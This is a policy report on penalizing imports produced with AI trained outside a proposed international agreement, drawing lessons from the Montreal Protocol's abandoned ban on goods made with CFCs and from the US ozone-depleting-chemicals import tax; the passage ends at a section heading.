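# Penalizing goods and services produced with AI trained outside an international agreement

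## What would it mean to penalize the products of AI trained outside an agreement?

Several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed an international agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Countries that joined (members) would accept common rules on how developers train such models, and some body would check compliance. The agreement would also have to settle how members treat countries that stay out. Most proposals withhold something from non-members, above all the specialized chips that training depends on. Withholding chips is a chip penalty. Members could go further and ban, tax or otherwise restrict goods and services that non-members produced with the help of an outside-trained model, meaning one whose training did not follow the rules. Such a restriction is an output penalty.

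In its widest form, an output penalty would cover even goods that contain no software. Suppose a drug company in a non-member country uses a model trained outside the agreement to find promising molecules, makes and tests them in an ordinary laboratory, and ships a tablet. A chemist could not tell the tablet from one that researchers had designed without AI, but the penalty would still stop it at a member's border. The nearest precedent is discouraging. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, provided for a ban on products made with those substances but not containing them, and its parties found the ban infeasible in 1993.

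No binding agreement on frontier AI exists yet, so "member" and "non-member" are still hypothetical categories. Existing groupings are loose. The Jerusalem Post reports that about two dozen countries have joined Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals, and Kazakhstan has joined both it and a rival Chinese coalition.

### Training and use

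Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that applies them to an input. Training sets the weights. A cluster of chips processes vast amounts of text or other data, repeatedly measuring how far the model's output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly. Developers first pre-train the model on broad data, then post-train it for particular tasks. When someone uses the model, chips compute a reply to their question or task without changing the weights.

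A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an application programming interface (API), which receives requests and returns answers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. In distillation, which doesn't require the weights, a developer collects one model's answers in bulk and trains a second model, often a smaller one, to reproduce them. A fine-tuned or distilled model may turn up in another country under another name, with much of the original's ability.

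AI does good or harm through its use, but the usual reason for a treaty to regulate training instead is that training is easier to detect. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) lists algorithms, data and computing power as the essential inputs, and suggests that computing power may be the easiest to control across borders, partly because a chip held by one owner can't be held by anyone else. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few firms can manage it, whereas running the finished model takes far less. The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips inside them, and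 only ASML makes the lithography machines on which those logic chips depend.

A treaty can also set a numerical limit on training, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) models an agreement as a cap on the computing power used to train any one model, which members raise once an agreed condition is met. The same cap will soon allow more capable models, because better algorithms need less arithmetic to reach a given level of ability. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting it.

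All of this works before a model exists. Afterwards, those outside the agreement have the advantage, because weights can be quickly downloaded across a border, many more people can run a model than could have trained it, and a determined state can steal one. An agreement that governs training among its members therefore leaves open what they should do about a model already trained elsewhere.

### What members could withhold, and what they could refuse

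The possible penalties form a rough order, from those that touch a few factories to those that touch most of a country's trade.

Refusing to sell chips, or the machines that make them, is the narrowest penalty and the one governments have practiced most. The United States already restricts AI chip exports under its own rules, without a treaty. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that determined which countries could import advanced chips, how many, and on what security conditions. The Trump administration began replacing it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged the administration to keep some system of country tiers and to use chips as leverage. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased licensing for sales of certain advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, as the law firm Mayer Brown reports in *Administration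 Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A chip penalty under a treaty would need many governments to maintain a common policy, and the United States has changed its own repeatedly in about a year.

A non-member without chips can rent computing time from cloud companies over the internet. To prevent this, members would have to stop their own data centers from serving customers in non-member countries. A non-member that trains no models can still run its call centers and laboratories on a member's model through an API, so members could also cut off that access. This has also happened outside any treaty. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to end all access to its newest models for people who were not US citizens, according to CEPA, a policy institute.

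The penalties described so far only withhold what members themselves supply, and each government has to watch its own exporters. The remaining penalties close the members' own markets. Members could refuse the outside-trained model itself, whether it arrives as an API subscription, a file of weights or software inside a device. They could also refuse what the model helped to make, which is an output penalty in the strict sense. To enforce that penalty, the authority has to find out whether a foreign seller used such a model, which the seller may prefer not to disclose.

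An output penalty reduces what a finished model can earn abroad without restricting its training, whereas a chip penalty makes training harder. The hope is that a government or company will decide the training run isn't worth its cost, or will join the agreement to regain its foreign customers.

An output penalty also differs from a general trade sanction, though proposals do not always distinguish the two. A general sanction penalizes a country's goods, such as bananas or steel, because of its government's behavior, and a customs officer needs to know only where a shipment comes from. An output penalty applies only if an outside-trained model was used to make the product. It would exempt bananas grown without such a model, even if they came from a sanctioned country. It would cover a drug from a friendly country, or even a fellow member of the agreement, if a laboratory there had downloaded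 an outside-trained model's weights and used them to develop it.

### A certificate for countries

The fullest design for an output penalty is still the one that Trager and colleagues published in 2023. Its twelve authors came from universities, research institutes and Microsoft. They wanted to spread minimum safety rules for AI around the world without sending international inspectors into the leading companies. Their plan covers only civilian AI and excludes anything a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

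The proposal centers on a new body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set standards with national regulators and certify the jurisdictions, in practice countries, that meet them. It would not certify companies or individual models. A country would qualify if it had written the standards into law and could show that it enforced them. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards might require licenses for developing and deploying any model that takes more than about 10^24 FLOP to train, for firms that train large models, and for data centers with more than roughly 1,000 high-end chips. Each country's own regulator would carry out inspections, which matters to states with leading laboratories because they would fear that international inspectors might pass their secrets to rivals. A small country without an effective regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor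 its firms.

The model for such penalties is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but does not impose penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration can then bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and other large markets have related policies. Shipping works in a similar way, as does the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defenses against money laundering and puts countries with weak defenses on a grey or a black list. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, though they concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. The increase is evidence that market pressure gets countries to adopt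 rules, but it is harder to know whether it gets the rules obeyed, and the same uncertainty would apply to AI.

The aviation analogy is weaker for outputs because a product may not show which AI was used to make it. An airline has a known nationality and its aircraft has to land, but nothing on a gearbox identifies the model that helped to design it three years ago.

Certified countries would enforce the plan through market access. They would pass domestic laws barring imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to export chips and other inputs there. In the basic version, each government decides whether to pass such laws. In the stronger version, a country must pass them to be certified. Trager and colleagues favor the stronger version because a country that punishes an offender loses some trade, so every government would rather leave the punishment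 to others, and often nobody acts. If certification requires barring uncertified imports, a country that fails to do so risks losing its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

They also note that the stronger agreement would be harder to launch, because its founders must commit to restricting trade from the outset. It would also be brittle, because if one key market left, others might follow, and the agreement could revert to the basic version or disappear. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack write that a commitment to ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified jurisdictions would be one of the standards, while a ban on exporting chips only "could" be another. This reverses the usual order of priority, in which chips come first and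 outputs come last, if they are mentioned at all.

### "Embody AI" or "AI products"

How much the import bar would catch depends on its wording, and Trager and colleagues word it in several ways. In the abstract, it covers "goods whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. The executive summary uses "integrate" instead of "embody". Under the narrower version in the enforcement chapter, states would admit only "relevant AI products" whose supply chains stay within certified jurisdictions. A later list of what participating states would do contains the widest version, which requires "any AI involved in product development" to come from training in a certified jurisdiction.

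A bar on relevant AI products would stop a household robot that runs an outside-trained model, but not the tablet, unless a regulator classified medicines as AI products. A bar on products developed with any AI involvement would stop both, along with a shirt whose designer asked a chatbot to suggest a pattern. "Embody" and "integrate" could be read to include or exclude the tablet, since its supply chain included a model but the tablet itself does not.

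The narrow reading is close to ordinary product regulation. An authority can buy the robot, open it and examine the software, though it may struggle to tell whose model it has found. Under the wide reading, the evidence is in a design office abroad and may never have been written down. The wide reading also covers far more trade. Once engineers and clerks routinely use AI, a ban on every product that involved an outside-trained model at any stage is close to an embargo on every country where such models are in common use.

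On the other hand, the leverage comes from the wide reading. A country that exports cars and chemicals but hardly any AI would lose very little under the narrow bar, so that bar would give it little reason to join. It would have more reason to join if the bar also covered its cars.

The texts also differ on which location counts. The enforcement chapter's test is based on the countries the supply chain passes through, while the test in the list of duties is based on where the training took place. A robot from an uncertified country that runs a model trained in a certified one fails the first test and passes the second. The tablet could pass the first and fail the second if its maker is in a certified country but uses open weights trained outside one. Customs services have long experience of establishing where goods come from, but much less of establishing where a piece of software's weights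 were trained.

The widest wording appears in the list of what states would have to do, so it is hard to dismiss as loose drafting, even in a document mainly about institutions. Trager and colleagues recognize part of the difficulty. They note that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they describe chain-of-custody auditing, in which every handler of certified timber keeps records because nobody can tell certified from uncertified wood by looking. They say digital goods can pose the same problem and point to techniques for marking them. But their enforcement chapter gives no procedure for showing which model a foreign manufacturer used.

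### Proposals that stop short of the product

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that artificial superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so the treaty on their book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is much stricter than the IAIO plan. Its parties would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would begin to require a license. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance notice to a new international agency, which could refuse or pause them.

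The draft sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, and requires the agency's authorization even for sales of other advanced chips. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site notes that non-members could still rent chips inside member countries, under the agency's monitoring. It adds that restrictions "could go further" and ban non-members from renting those chips through the cloud or using AI models through APIs. The commentary considers only restrictions on what members supply to non-members.

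The other articles do not fill the gap, because none of them restricts a good or service based on the model that helped make it. One lets the agency's council call for sanctions against a member that breaks the treaty. Another lists trade restrictions, economic sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans among the steps that should normally come before sabotage or military force against anyone credibly suspected of working toward superintelligence. Those trade restrictions could well include an import ban, but the suspected project would trigger it, regardless of how the banned products were made.

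This is less of an oversight than it may seem. The draft's annotations treat a superintelligence built by a non-signatory as a danger on par with a mass thermonuclear exchange, and a customs duty on tablets would not address a danger of that scale. An output penalty suits an agreement whose drafters expect outsiders to keep training and trading for years and want to influence their decisions. Trager and colleagues had that kind of agreement in mind.

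Proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep to the same limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a fifteen-article agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Enforcement under the draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* also mentions asset restrictions, with narrowly targeted cyber and military operations as a last resort.

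A plan from two safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, comes closer to penalizing outputs. Middle powers, countries that cannot win an AI race themselves, would form a coalition to put pressure on the superpowers. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If dangerous research continued, they would escalate through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. The import restrictions would block the outside-trained model itself, and the embargoes would cover the tablet along with everything else the country sells. No step in between singles out goods that the model helped to make.

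Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the plan is honest about what such pressure would take, but he sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. The burden of a penalty depends on which countries are outside the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that China and the NATO countries have all signed, leaving only a few states with much weaker AI industries outside. Penalizing their products would add modestly to customs work. In the middle-power plan, the outsiders may at first include the United States and China, and a penalty on their AI-assisted products would affect a large part of the members' imports.

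Economists have proposed something similar for different reasons. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that companies gain from deploying AI agents whose work nobody has checked, while everyone bears the risk. One of their remedies is a coalition of democracies that would impose digital border measures on uncertified agent services. These measures would apply to work as well as software, since an AI agent may sell finished bookkeeping or code, though the model still delivers that work directly. They also observe that open weights are already in circulation, which no border measure can undo.

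Some governments may already have some of the rules and enforcement powers needed to penalize services. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index, grades countries partly on whether their compliance reviews or market-access rules cover AI services from abroad, and whether they can enforce their rules against foreign providers. Its criteria for cross-border enforcement cover the provider of the AI but not a manufacturer that used it.

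Among published proposals, the widest wording of Trager and colleagues is therefore more or less the only one that would cover the tablet. Putting it into practice would first require a way to trace the use of a particular model. Testing the tablet would not reveal which model was used, so proof would have to come from records held by the company that stands to lose the sale. A country would also need to be allowed to turn away a product because of how it was made, even if it is otherwise like one the country admits. The legal appendix to *International Governance of Civilian AI* says that at first sight this is allowed, assuming the controls are effective at reducing the risks from AI.

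## Why did the Montreal Protocol never ban products made with ozone-depleting substances?

In the 1980s, electronics factories washed circuit boards with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, stable and non-toxic. The solvent evaporated, so a buyer could not tell from the board how the factory had cleaned it, just as a chemist could not tell from a drug tablet which AI model had helped to design it. Other industries used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosols and blow foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so countries that gave up the chemicals would gain little if factories elsewhere took over the business.

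The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989. Its parties, the countries that joined, agreed to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze those of three halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals, from 1993. Developed countries soon agreed to give up halons by the end of 1993 and CFCs by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses. Article 4 of the treaty governs trade with non-parties. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the article had two purposes: to get more countries to join, and to stop producers from moving to those that did not.

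### From the chemical to the circuit board

Article 4 first restricts trade in the chemicals themselves. Parties had to stop importing the original eight from non-parties from January 1990. The original 1987 export rules were looser. Only developing countries had to stop selling the chemicals to non-parties, starting in 1993. Developed countries could keep selling to them, but from that year those exports would count toward their own consumption limits. Amendments then extended the export ban to every party. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows the 1987 wording beside the amended text.

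In Nairobi in June 1991, the parties adopted a list of products that contain the chemicals, *Annex D* (UN Environment Programme, 1991). It has six categories: vehicle air conditioners; refrigerators and other cooling equipment; aerosols, except medical ones; portable fire extinguishers; insulation boards, panels and pipe covers; and pre-polymers, a raw material for foam. Household belongings are exempt. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. A customs officer can recognize a refrigerator, and a laboratory can test the gas inside.

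Circuit boards come under paragraph 4, which covers products "produced with, but not containing" the chemicals. The original text gave the parties five years to determine whether it was feasible to ban or restrict imports of these products from non-parties. If they decided it was, they would draw up another list, and each party that did not object would have a year to ban or restrict the goods on it. The treaty therefore committed governments only to a study, since any of them could decline to apply the list.

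A non-party could avoid all of these restrictions by complying with the Protocol without joining it. Paragraph 8 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds it in full compliance and it has submitted data to show this. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director to the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (1993) lists twelve countries outside the Protocol that had submitted data, including Vietnam and Madagascar. It also lists eleven parties, including Belgium and Turkey, that had not ratified a 1990 amendment adding more chemicals and so counted as non-parties for those chemicals. In 1994 the parties accepted the data from two applicants, and UNEP's *Decision VI/4* (1994) records that Poland and Turkey had shown full compliance for the previous year.

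Under the exemption, a country's conduct mattered more than whether it had signed, much as it would under the certificate that Trager and colleagues propose for AI. The exemption also gave the parties a better defense against a charge of unfair discrimination under trade law. But it applied only to whole countries, so a firm that had stopped using CFCs could not qualify separately if its country had not stopped.

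### What the experts found in 1993

The parties referred the feasibility question to their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing body of outside experts. The panel gave its reasons in its own summary, which opens UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993).

By definition, these products no longer contained the chemical. To identify them, an importing country could test for any remaining traces or send inspectors to the factory. The panel thought inspection would be administratively feasible only if the exporting companies and their governments cooperated. A government that had refused to join the treaty had little reason to cooperate.

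Tests would work for a limited group of products. Inspectors could screen suspect goods with a portable gas chromatograph, which separates the substances in a sample, and a laboratory could confirm the result with a mass spectrometer. One type of detector could pick up CFCs at a few parts per billion. But no agreed procedure existed for taking or testing samples, and some tests would destroy the product. No one had decided either how much residue would make a product count as "made with" CFCs, and without a threshold, a test that detects a few parts per billion could flag almost any product.

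The panel saw no feasible test for other products, because little or no residue would remain. These included electronic and metal parts that factories had cleaned with the solvents, and plastics and drugs whose makers had used the solvents to release the product from its mold. The panel considered a forensic test for a chemical "fingerprint" in the dirt left on a part after cleaning, but it knew of no study that had tried this.

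Even with a good test, customs officers would not have known which goods to test. Virtually any traded product might contain a component made with a controlled substance, and no customs code could separate the suspect goods from the rest.

Another of the panel's objections was timing. If the parties approved the idea in 1993, they could adopt a list in 1994 at the earliest. The list would enter into force late in 1995, and the import bans would follow a year later. By then developed countries would have gone almost three years without halons and some months without CFCs. The panel also pointed out that nearly every country that manufactured such goods on a large scale had already joined the Protocol. It suggested that the parties consider whether more import restrictions would add much to the incentive to join, given the bans already in force.

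The panel became more doubtful over the following months. Stephen Andersen, one of its co-chairs, told government delegates in Geneva that a ban was not practicable, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1993). When the parties met in Bangkok that November, he told them that a ban was not technically feasible for the vast majority of the products and that identifying the rest would be extremely complicated and expensive. UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) records that the panel now believed additional restrictions would not bring in any more countries. According to the OECD's later summary, the panel judged that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. This was an expert judgment, since the panel's summary contains no estimate of either.

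The parties agreed, declaring in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that it was not feasible "at this stage" to ban or restrict such imports under the Protocol. They asked the panel to review the question at regular intervals, but in 1997 the OECD considered it unlikely that the parties would ever revive the measure. Paragraph 4 is still in the treaty, but none of the treaty's annexes lists products made with the chemicals.

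### Two later decisions

Two later cases help separate the detection problem from timing. The first concerned carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and some additional CFCs, which the parties had brought under control in 1990. Article 4 called for a list of products containing them, a counterpart to Annex D. Because these products contained the chemicals, the hardest part of the 1993 problem did not arise, but the parties still abandoned the list. UNEP's *Decision VI/12*, from 1994, gives three reasons: the phase-out date had moved up from 2000 to 1996, an overwhelming majority of countries had ratified, and the work would be out of proportion to any benefit. Timing and high membership were therefore enough to prevent a product ban even when the products contained the chemicals.

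For methyl bromide, by contrast, the main obstacle was the difficulty of detecting its use. Growers and shippers use this pesticide to fumigate soil, crops and storage spaces. In 1997 its phase-out was still years away (2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing ones), so a ban on products would have had time to work. The parties banned trade in the chemical with non-parties but added no provision for goods produced with it. The OECD explains that traces might remain on some crops but would be very hard to verify, and that it was practically impossible to establish whether someone had used the pesticide during production.

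The parties attached versions of paragraph 4 to the chemicals they added in 1990 and 1992, but they have not written a similar clause since. They later extended the import ban to several more groups of chemicals, including the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, without requiring a study of goods made with those chemicals.

### Did the threat work anyway?

The clause never took effect, but it may have served its purpose before 1993 by encouraging countries to join the protocol. The best evidence is South Korea. In 1989 Korea exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, mainly to the United States and Europe. It could probably have managed without imported chemicals, since its own output of ozone-depleting substances rose from 36 percent of consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990. It also expected giving them up to cost much more than any aid it would get. Yet Korea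 joined in 1992, the year before the panel reported. The OECD calls Korea perhaps the most important example of a country that joined because of the trade provisions.

Annex D supports this reading, because its six categories include air conditioners and refrigerators but not televisions or circuit boards. If Article 4 threatened the bulk of Korea's electronics exports, the threat came from paragraph 4. Korean manufacturers could not know in 1990 or 1991 that the experts would find a ban infeasible, and they had to decide what kind of factories to build before finding out.

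The threat's role in Korea's decision to join is still an inference from timing and trade figures. The OECD review quotes no Korean official, and it lists several other reasons for joining. Concern about ozone had grown, parties offered help with new technology, and countries with low consumption per head, including Korea, could delay the controls for ten years. Even if the threat did lead Korea to join, the delay allowed its consumption to grow. Korea consumed about 15 percent more CFCs and halons in 1994 than in 1986, according to the OECD's figures.

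Financial help mattered more than the threat of trade bans to the largest developing countries. Large countries that could make their own CFCs and sell mainly at home had little to fear from losing foreign markets. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the parties met in London in 1990. India and China, with almost 40 percent of the world's people, made clear they would not join without adequate financial help. The parties responded with the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. It began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus another $80 million to cover India and China. As large developing countries joined, the trade bans became more effective against the remaining non-parties, because they had fewer customers and suppliers left among themselves.

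Industry was also moving away from CFCs. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in 1986 that it could bring substitutes to market within about five years, given the right incentives. According to UNEP's summary of the panel's report, more than 60 manufacturers in five countries had stopped using CFC-113, a CFC used as a solvent, in their operations worldwide by May 1993. Some substitutes saved money. Texas Instruments cut its annual cleaning costs by more than $300,000 by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

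Buyers began avoiding CFCs before the law required them to. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, before Annex D took effect, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. Exporters that were losing sales had reason to switch, regardless of what customs officers might later be able to detect.

Many of these pressures peaked at the same time. In the year or so before the panel reported, the export ban on the original chemicals and the import ban on Annex D products both took effect, and the parties made the Multilateral Fund permanent. UNEP counted 122 parties by September 1993, 28 of which had ratified since the previous November. The OECD concludes that nobody can isolate the contribution of each factor, and that the combination of trade restrictions and money created the incentive. Paragraph 4 probably mattered to a few countries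 with large exports of electronics and similar goods, but it cannot have mattered much to India and China, or to poor countries that exported few manufactured products.

The drafters of an AI agreement could not easily make the same threat. Paragraph 4 may have worked because exporters were uncertain whether a ban would follow, and Decision V/17 ended that uncertainty in 1993. A government deciding whether to stay outside an AI agreement can read that decision and discount a similar clause, unless the members can explain at the outset how they would prove that a producer used a model trained outside the agreement.

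### CFCs and AI as inputs

AI and CFCs are most alike in that both can be used to make a product without leaving a detectable trace in it. AI is, if anything, harder to detect, because a solvent touches the circuit board and might leave a few molecules behind, whereas a model contributes only information. AI is also widely used, as CFCs were, so a rule on products "made with" AI would need a threshold just as much as one on CFCs did.

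Inspection is also harder for AI. A factory that uses CFCs has to buy the solvent, store it and run it through machines, all of which an inspector can check. A design office can use AI with only an internet connection or a downloaded file, which leaves much less to inspect.

The Protocol also had trouble distinguishing new CFCs from recycled ones, a problem that resembles distinguishing models trained outside an agreement from those trained inside it. It allowed trade in recycled CFCs after new production had ended, but new and recycled chemicals can be identical. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled, and illegal trade reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. In 1997 the parties agreed to license every import and export so that governments at both ends could compare their records. Such a system can work without a chemical test, but it depends on honest licensing by the exporting country,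 which members of an AI agreement would lack when dealing with a non-member. The United States had meanwhile acted without a test by taxing certain imports made with ozone-depleting chemicals.

In other respects, CFCs were much easier to control than AI. The original treaty covered eight chemicals with fixed formulas, whereas developers keep releasing new AI models and users keep modifying the open-weight ones. Factories also used up their CFCs and had to buy more, so the ban on trade in the chemicals put continuing pressure on them without anyone having to examine products. Denying chips to a non-member may slow its next training run, but it leaves the non-member with the weights it already has. Supply-side penalties would therefore be less effective in an AI agreement than they were in the Protocol, and the agreement might have to rely more on an output penalty.

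The availability of substitutes is a less clear-cut difference between CFCs and AI. An exporter could switch from a model trained outside the agreement to a member's model, perhaps with little loss, depending on the agreement's rules. If the rules mainly require licenses and safety tests, members' models might be about as capable as those trained outside. Under a strict cap on training, the models trained outside could become more capable, and each exporter that switched would give up a growing advantage. Users of CFCs seldom faced that prospect, since the alternatives were often better or cheaper than they had feared.

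World production and consumption of CFCs and halons had fallen by about 60 percent by 1993, and a ban on products made with these substances would have taken effect just after developed countries had finished phasing the substances out. AI use is growing and has no comparable foreseeable end date, so the panel's argument about timing does not apply to AI. A workable output penalty could stay useful for many years, but customs officers would have more goods to check every year.

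## How have governments penalized production methods they cannot see in the product?

Since January 1990, the United States has taxed imports manufactured with ozone-depleting chemicals, including electronics that no longer contain any. The Protocol's parties thought it infeasible to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. To enforce such a ban, a government must determine whether each shipment was made with the chemicals, but it can base a tax on an estimate of the quantity used when nobody will disclose the true figure.

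Congress also taxed the chemicals themselves, and American producers and importers pay this tax when they sell or use them. That tax alone would have favored foreign factories, because the United States could not tax the solvents they used. The importer of a finished product therefore owes the tax that would have been due if the chemicals used to make it had been sold in the United States. This evens out costs between American and foreign factories, and it applies equally whether or not the exporting country has joined the Protocol.

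### Estimating a chemical that has evaporated

The tax on a product is the weight of the chemical in pounds, times a base rate per pound, times an ozone-depletion factor, which compares the damage the chemical does with that of CFC-11. The law fixes the rate and the factor, but the weight is harder to determine. The Treasury regulation, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 52.4682-3 Imported taxable products*, gives three ways to do so.

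Under the exact method, the importer finds out what weight of each chemical the factory used and supports the figure with "sufficient and reliable information". A signed letter from the manufacturer may be enough if it identifies the product and gives the weights. If the factory used none, no tax is due.

An importer without such a letter uses the table method instead. The regulation lists products by name, usually with a tariff code, and gives most of them a preset weight. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, set each weight according to the predominant way of making the product, so the tax does not depend on what a particular factory used. In one of the regulation's examples, a factory cleans its video recorders with methyl chloroform, which has an ozone-depletion factor of 0.1. An importer who uses the table pays the same tax as if the factory had used CFC-113, which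 has a factor of 0.8.

If the importer has no exact figure and the table lists no weight, the tax is calculated by the value method, at 1 percent of the product's value at entry.

The regulation gives the example of an importer who sold 100 video recorders in early 1991. The table weight was 0.0586 pounds of CFC-113 per recorder, the base rate was $1.37 a pound, and the ozone-depletion factor was 0.8. The tax was therefore 0.0586 × $1.37 × 0.8 × 100, or $6.42, which is about six cents a recorder. The base rate has risen every year since 1995 and is $19.30 in 2026. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6627* lists the 2026 rate for CFC-113 as $15.44 a pound with the factor already applied, which would make the tax on the same 100 recorders $90.48.

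| Product | CFC-113 weight in the table (pounds) | Tax per item, 1991 | Tax per item, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 0.0014 | $0.002 | $0.02 |
| Laptop computer | 0.03567 | $0.04 | $0.55 |
| Television set | 0.0386 | $0.04 | $0.60 |
| Video recorder | 0.0586 | $0.06 | $0.90 |
| Television camera | 1.423 | $1.56 | $21.97 |

Because the drafters had no factory to inspect, they also had to define what counts as using a chemical. A chemical counts if it ends up in the product, if it escapes into the air during manufacture, or if the factory used it in some other way and can properly allocate part of its cost to the product. For example, the solvent that cleans a circuit board counts in full, while the coolant in the factory's air conditioning counts only to the extent that its cost can properly be allocated to the boards. Chemicals used to make components also count, no matter how many suppliers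 back they were used, but chemicals used to make protective packaging do not.

The table includes products as varied as bicycles with foam seats, aircraft and hospital monitors. A catch-all entry covers unlisted electronic goods, as well as products outside the electronics chapters if electronic components account for more than 15 percent of their cost. A list of exempt products includes toasters, dishwashers and floppy disk drives. Manufacturers and importers can petition to add a product, remove one or change its weight.

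Rooper (2024), in *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees*, a paper for the Climate Leadership Council, recommends this design for a carbon charge. Rooper argues that the 1 percent rate pushes importers to produce better data because it costs more than the other two methods. It can cost much more. On a $200 recorder in 1991, it would have come to $2, about thirty times the table amount. But the rate applies only where the table gives no weight, as with fire extinguishers and electronic games. For most electronics the default was the table amount, which in the early years was only a few cents an item, so importers had little reason to ask factories for data.

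### The trouble with letters

At first the exact method hardly mattered, because most electronics factories used CFC-113 and importers paid the table rate. By the mid-1990s most manufacturers had changed how they soldered and cleaned their boards, and importers began submitting letters stating that the weight was zero. The Tax Adviser's *Are You Properly Paying the Ozone-Depleting Chemicals Excise Tax?* (2010) reports that examiners accepted these letters, and that one from the company that assembled the finished product was enough.

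Examiners later became much less trusting. The IRS's *Excise Tax Ozone Depleting Chemicals Audit Techniques Guide (ATG)* (2007) reports that many foreign manufacturers claimed never to have used the chemicals, or to have stopped on January 1, 1990, the day the tax began, though major American companies had taken longer. Many letters did not identify the product, and were vague or came as faxes signed by junior staff. Foreign suppliers also had a strong motive to write whatever the importer needed, since refusing could lose them its business.

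The guide sets eight requirements for a letter. It must be an original on the manufacturer's letterhead, addressed to the importer and signed by an officer who can bind the company. It must state the weight of each chemical for each model, name the makers of the main components and describe the home country's policy under the Protocol. It must also describe the process that replaced the chemicals, including the month it started and the firm that sold the equipment. The agency's lawyers also wanted purchase invoices, and thought a notary or a government official should certify the letters. A letter from an assembler was no longer enough, because the component makers would have used the solvent.

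Importers struggled to meet these demands because the factories had often changed their processes more than ten years earlier, and the firms that made the boards might have no dealings with the importer. According to The Tax Adviser, examiners assumed that any product in the table was taxable until the importer proved otherwise, and some importers faced proposed assessments of several million dollars. The article objected that no published Treasury guidance supported the eight requirements. It was written by people who worked on the taxpayers' side, one of whom had been the regulation's principal drafter. The rule had at first accepted a signed letter, and its text had not changed, but in practice it had come close to reversing the burden of proof.

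In 1993 the Protocol's experts had seen no feasible test for cleaned electronic parts, but the IRS hired the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to develop a test for residues, which became available around 2006. Technicians remove the product's circuit boards, heat them in stages and analyze the gases they release. The test can detect a chemical but cannot show how much of it the factory used. If a reading exceeds the agency's threshold, the importer pays tax on the preset weight in the table, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS Taking Firm Approach to Ozone-Depleting Chemical Excise Tax Compliance* (2010).

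By then the table was badly out of date. Its weights described American factories of the early 1990s, and the tariff codes beside them had changed. After the codes were revised in 2007, the IRS told its examiners to go by the product's name even if the code did not match. The Tax Adviser warned that such mismatches could cause the table to cover goods that did not belong in it. The base rate also kept rising, so an importer without proof now pays about fourteen times the 1991 tax on a recorder, although the factory is far less likely to have used CFC-113.

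### Smuggled cylinders and untaxed recorders

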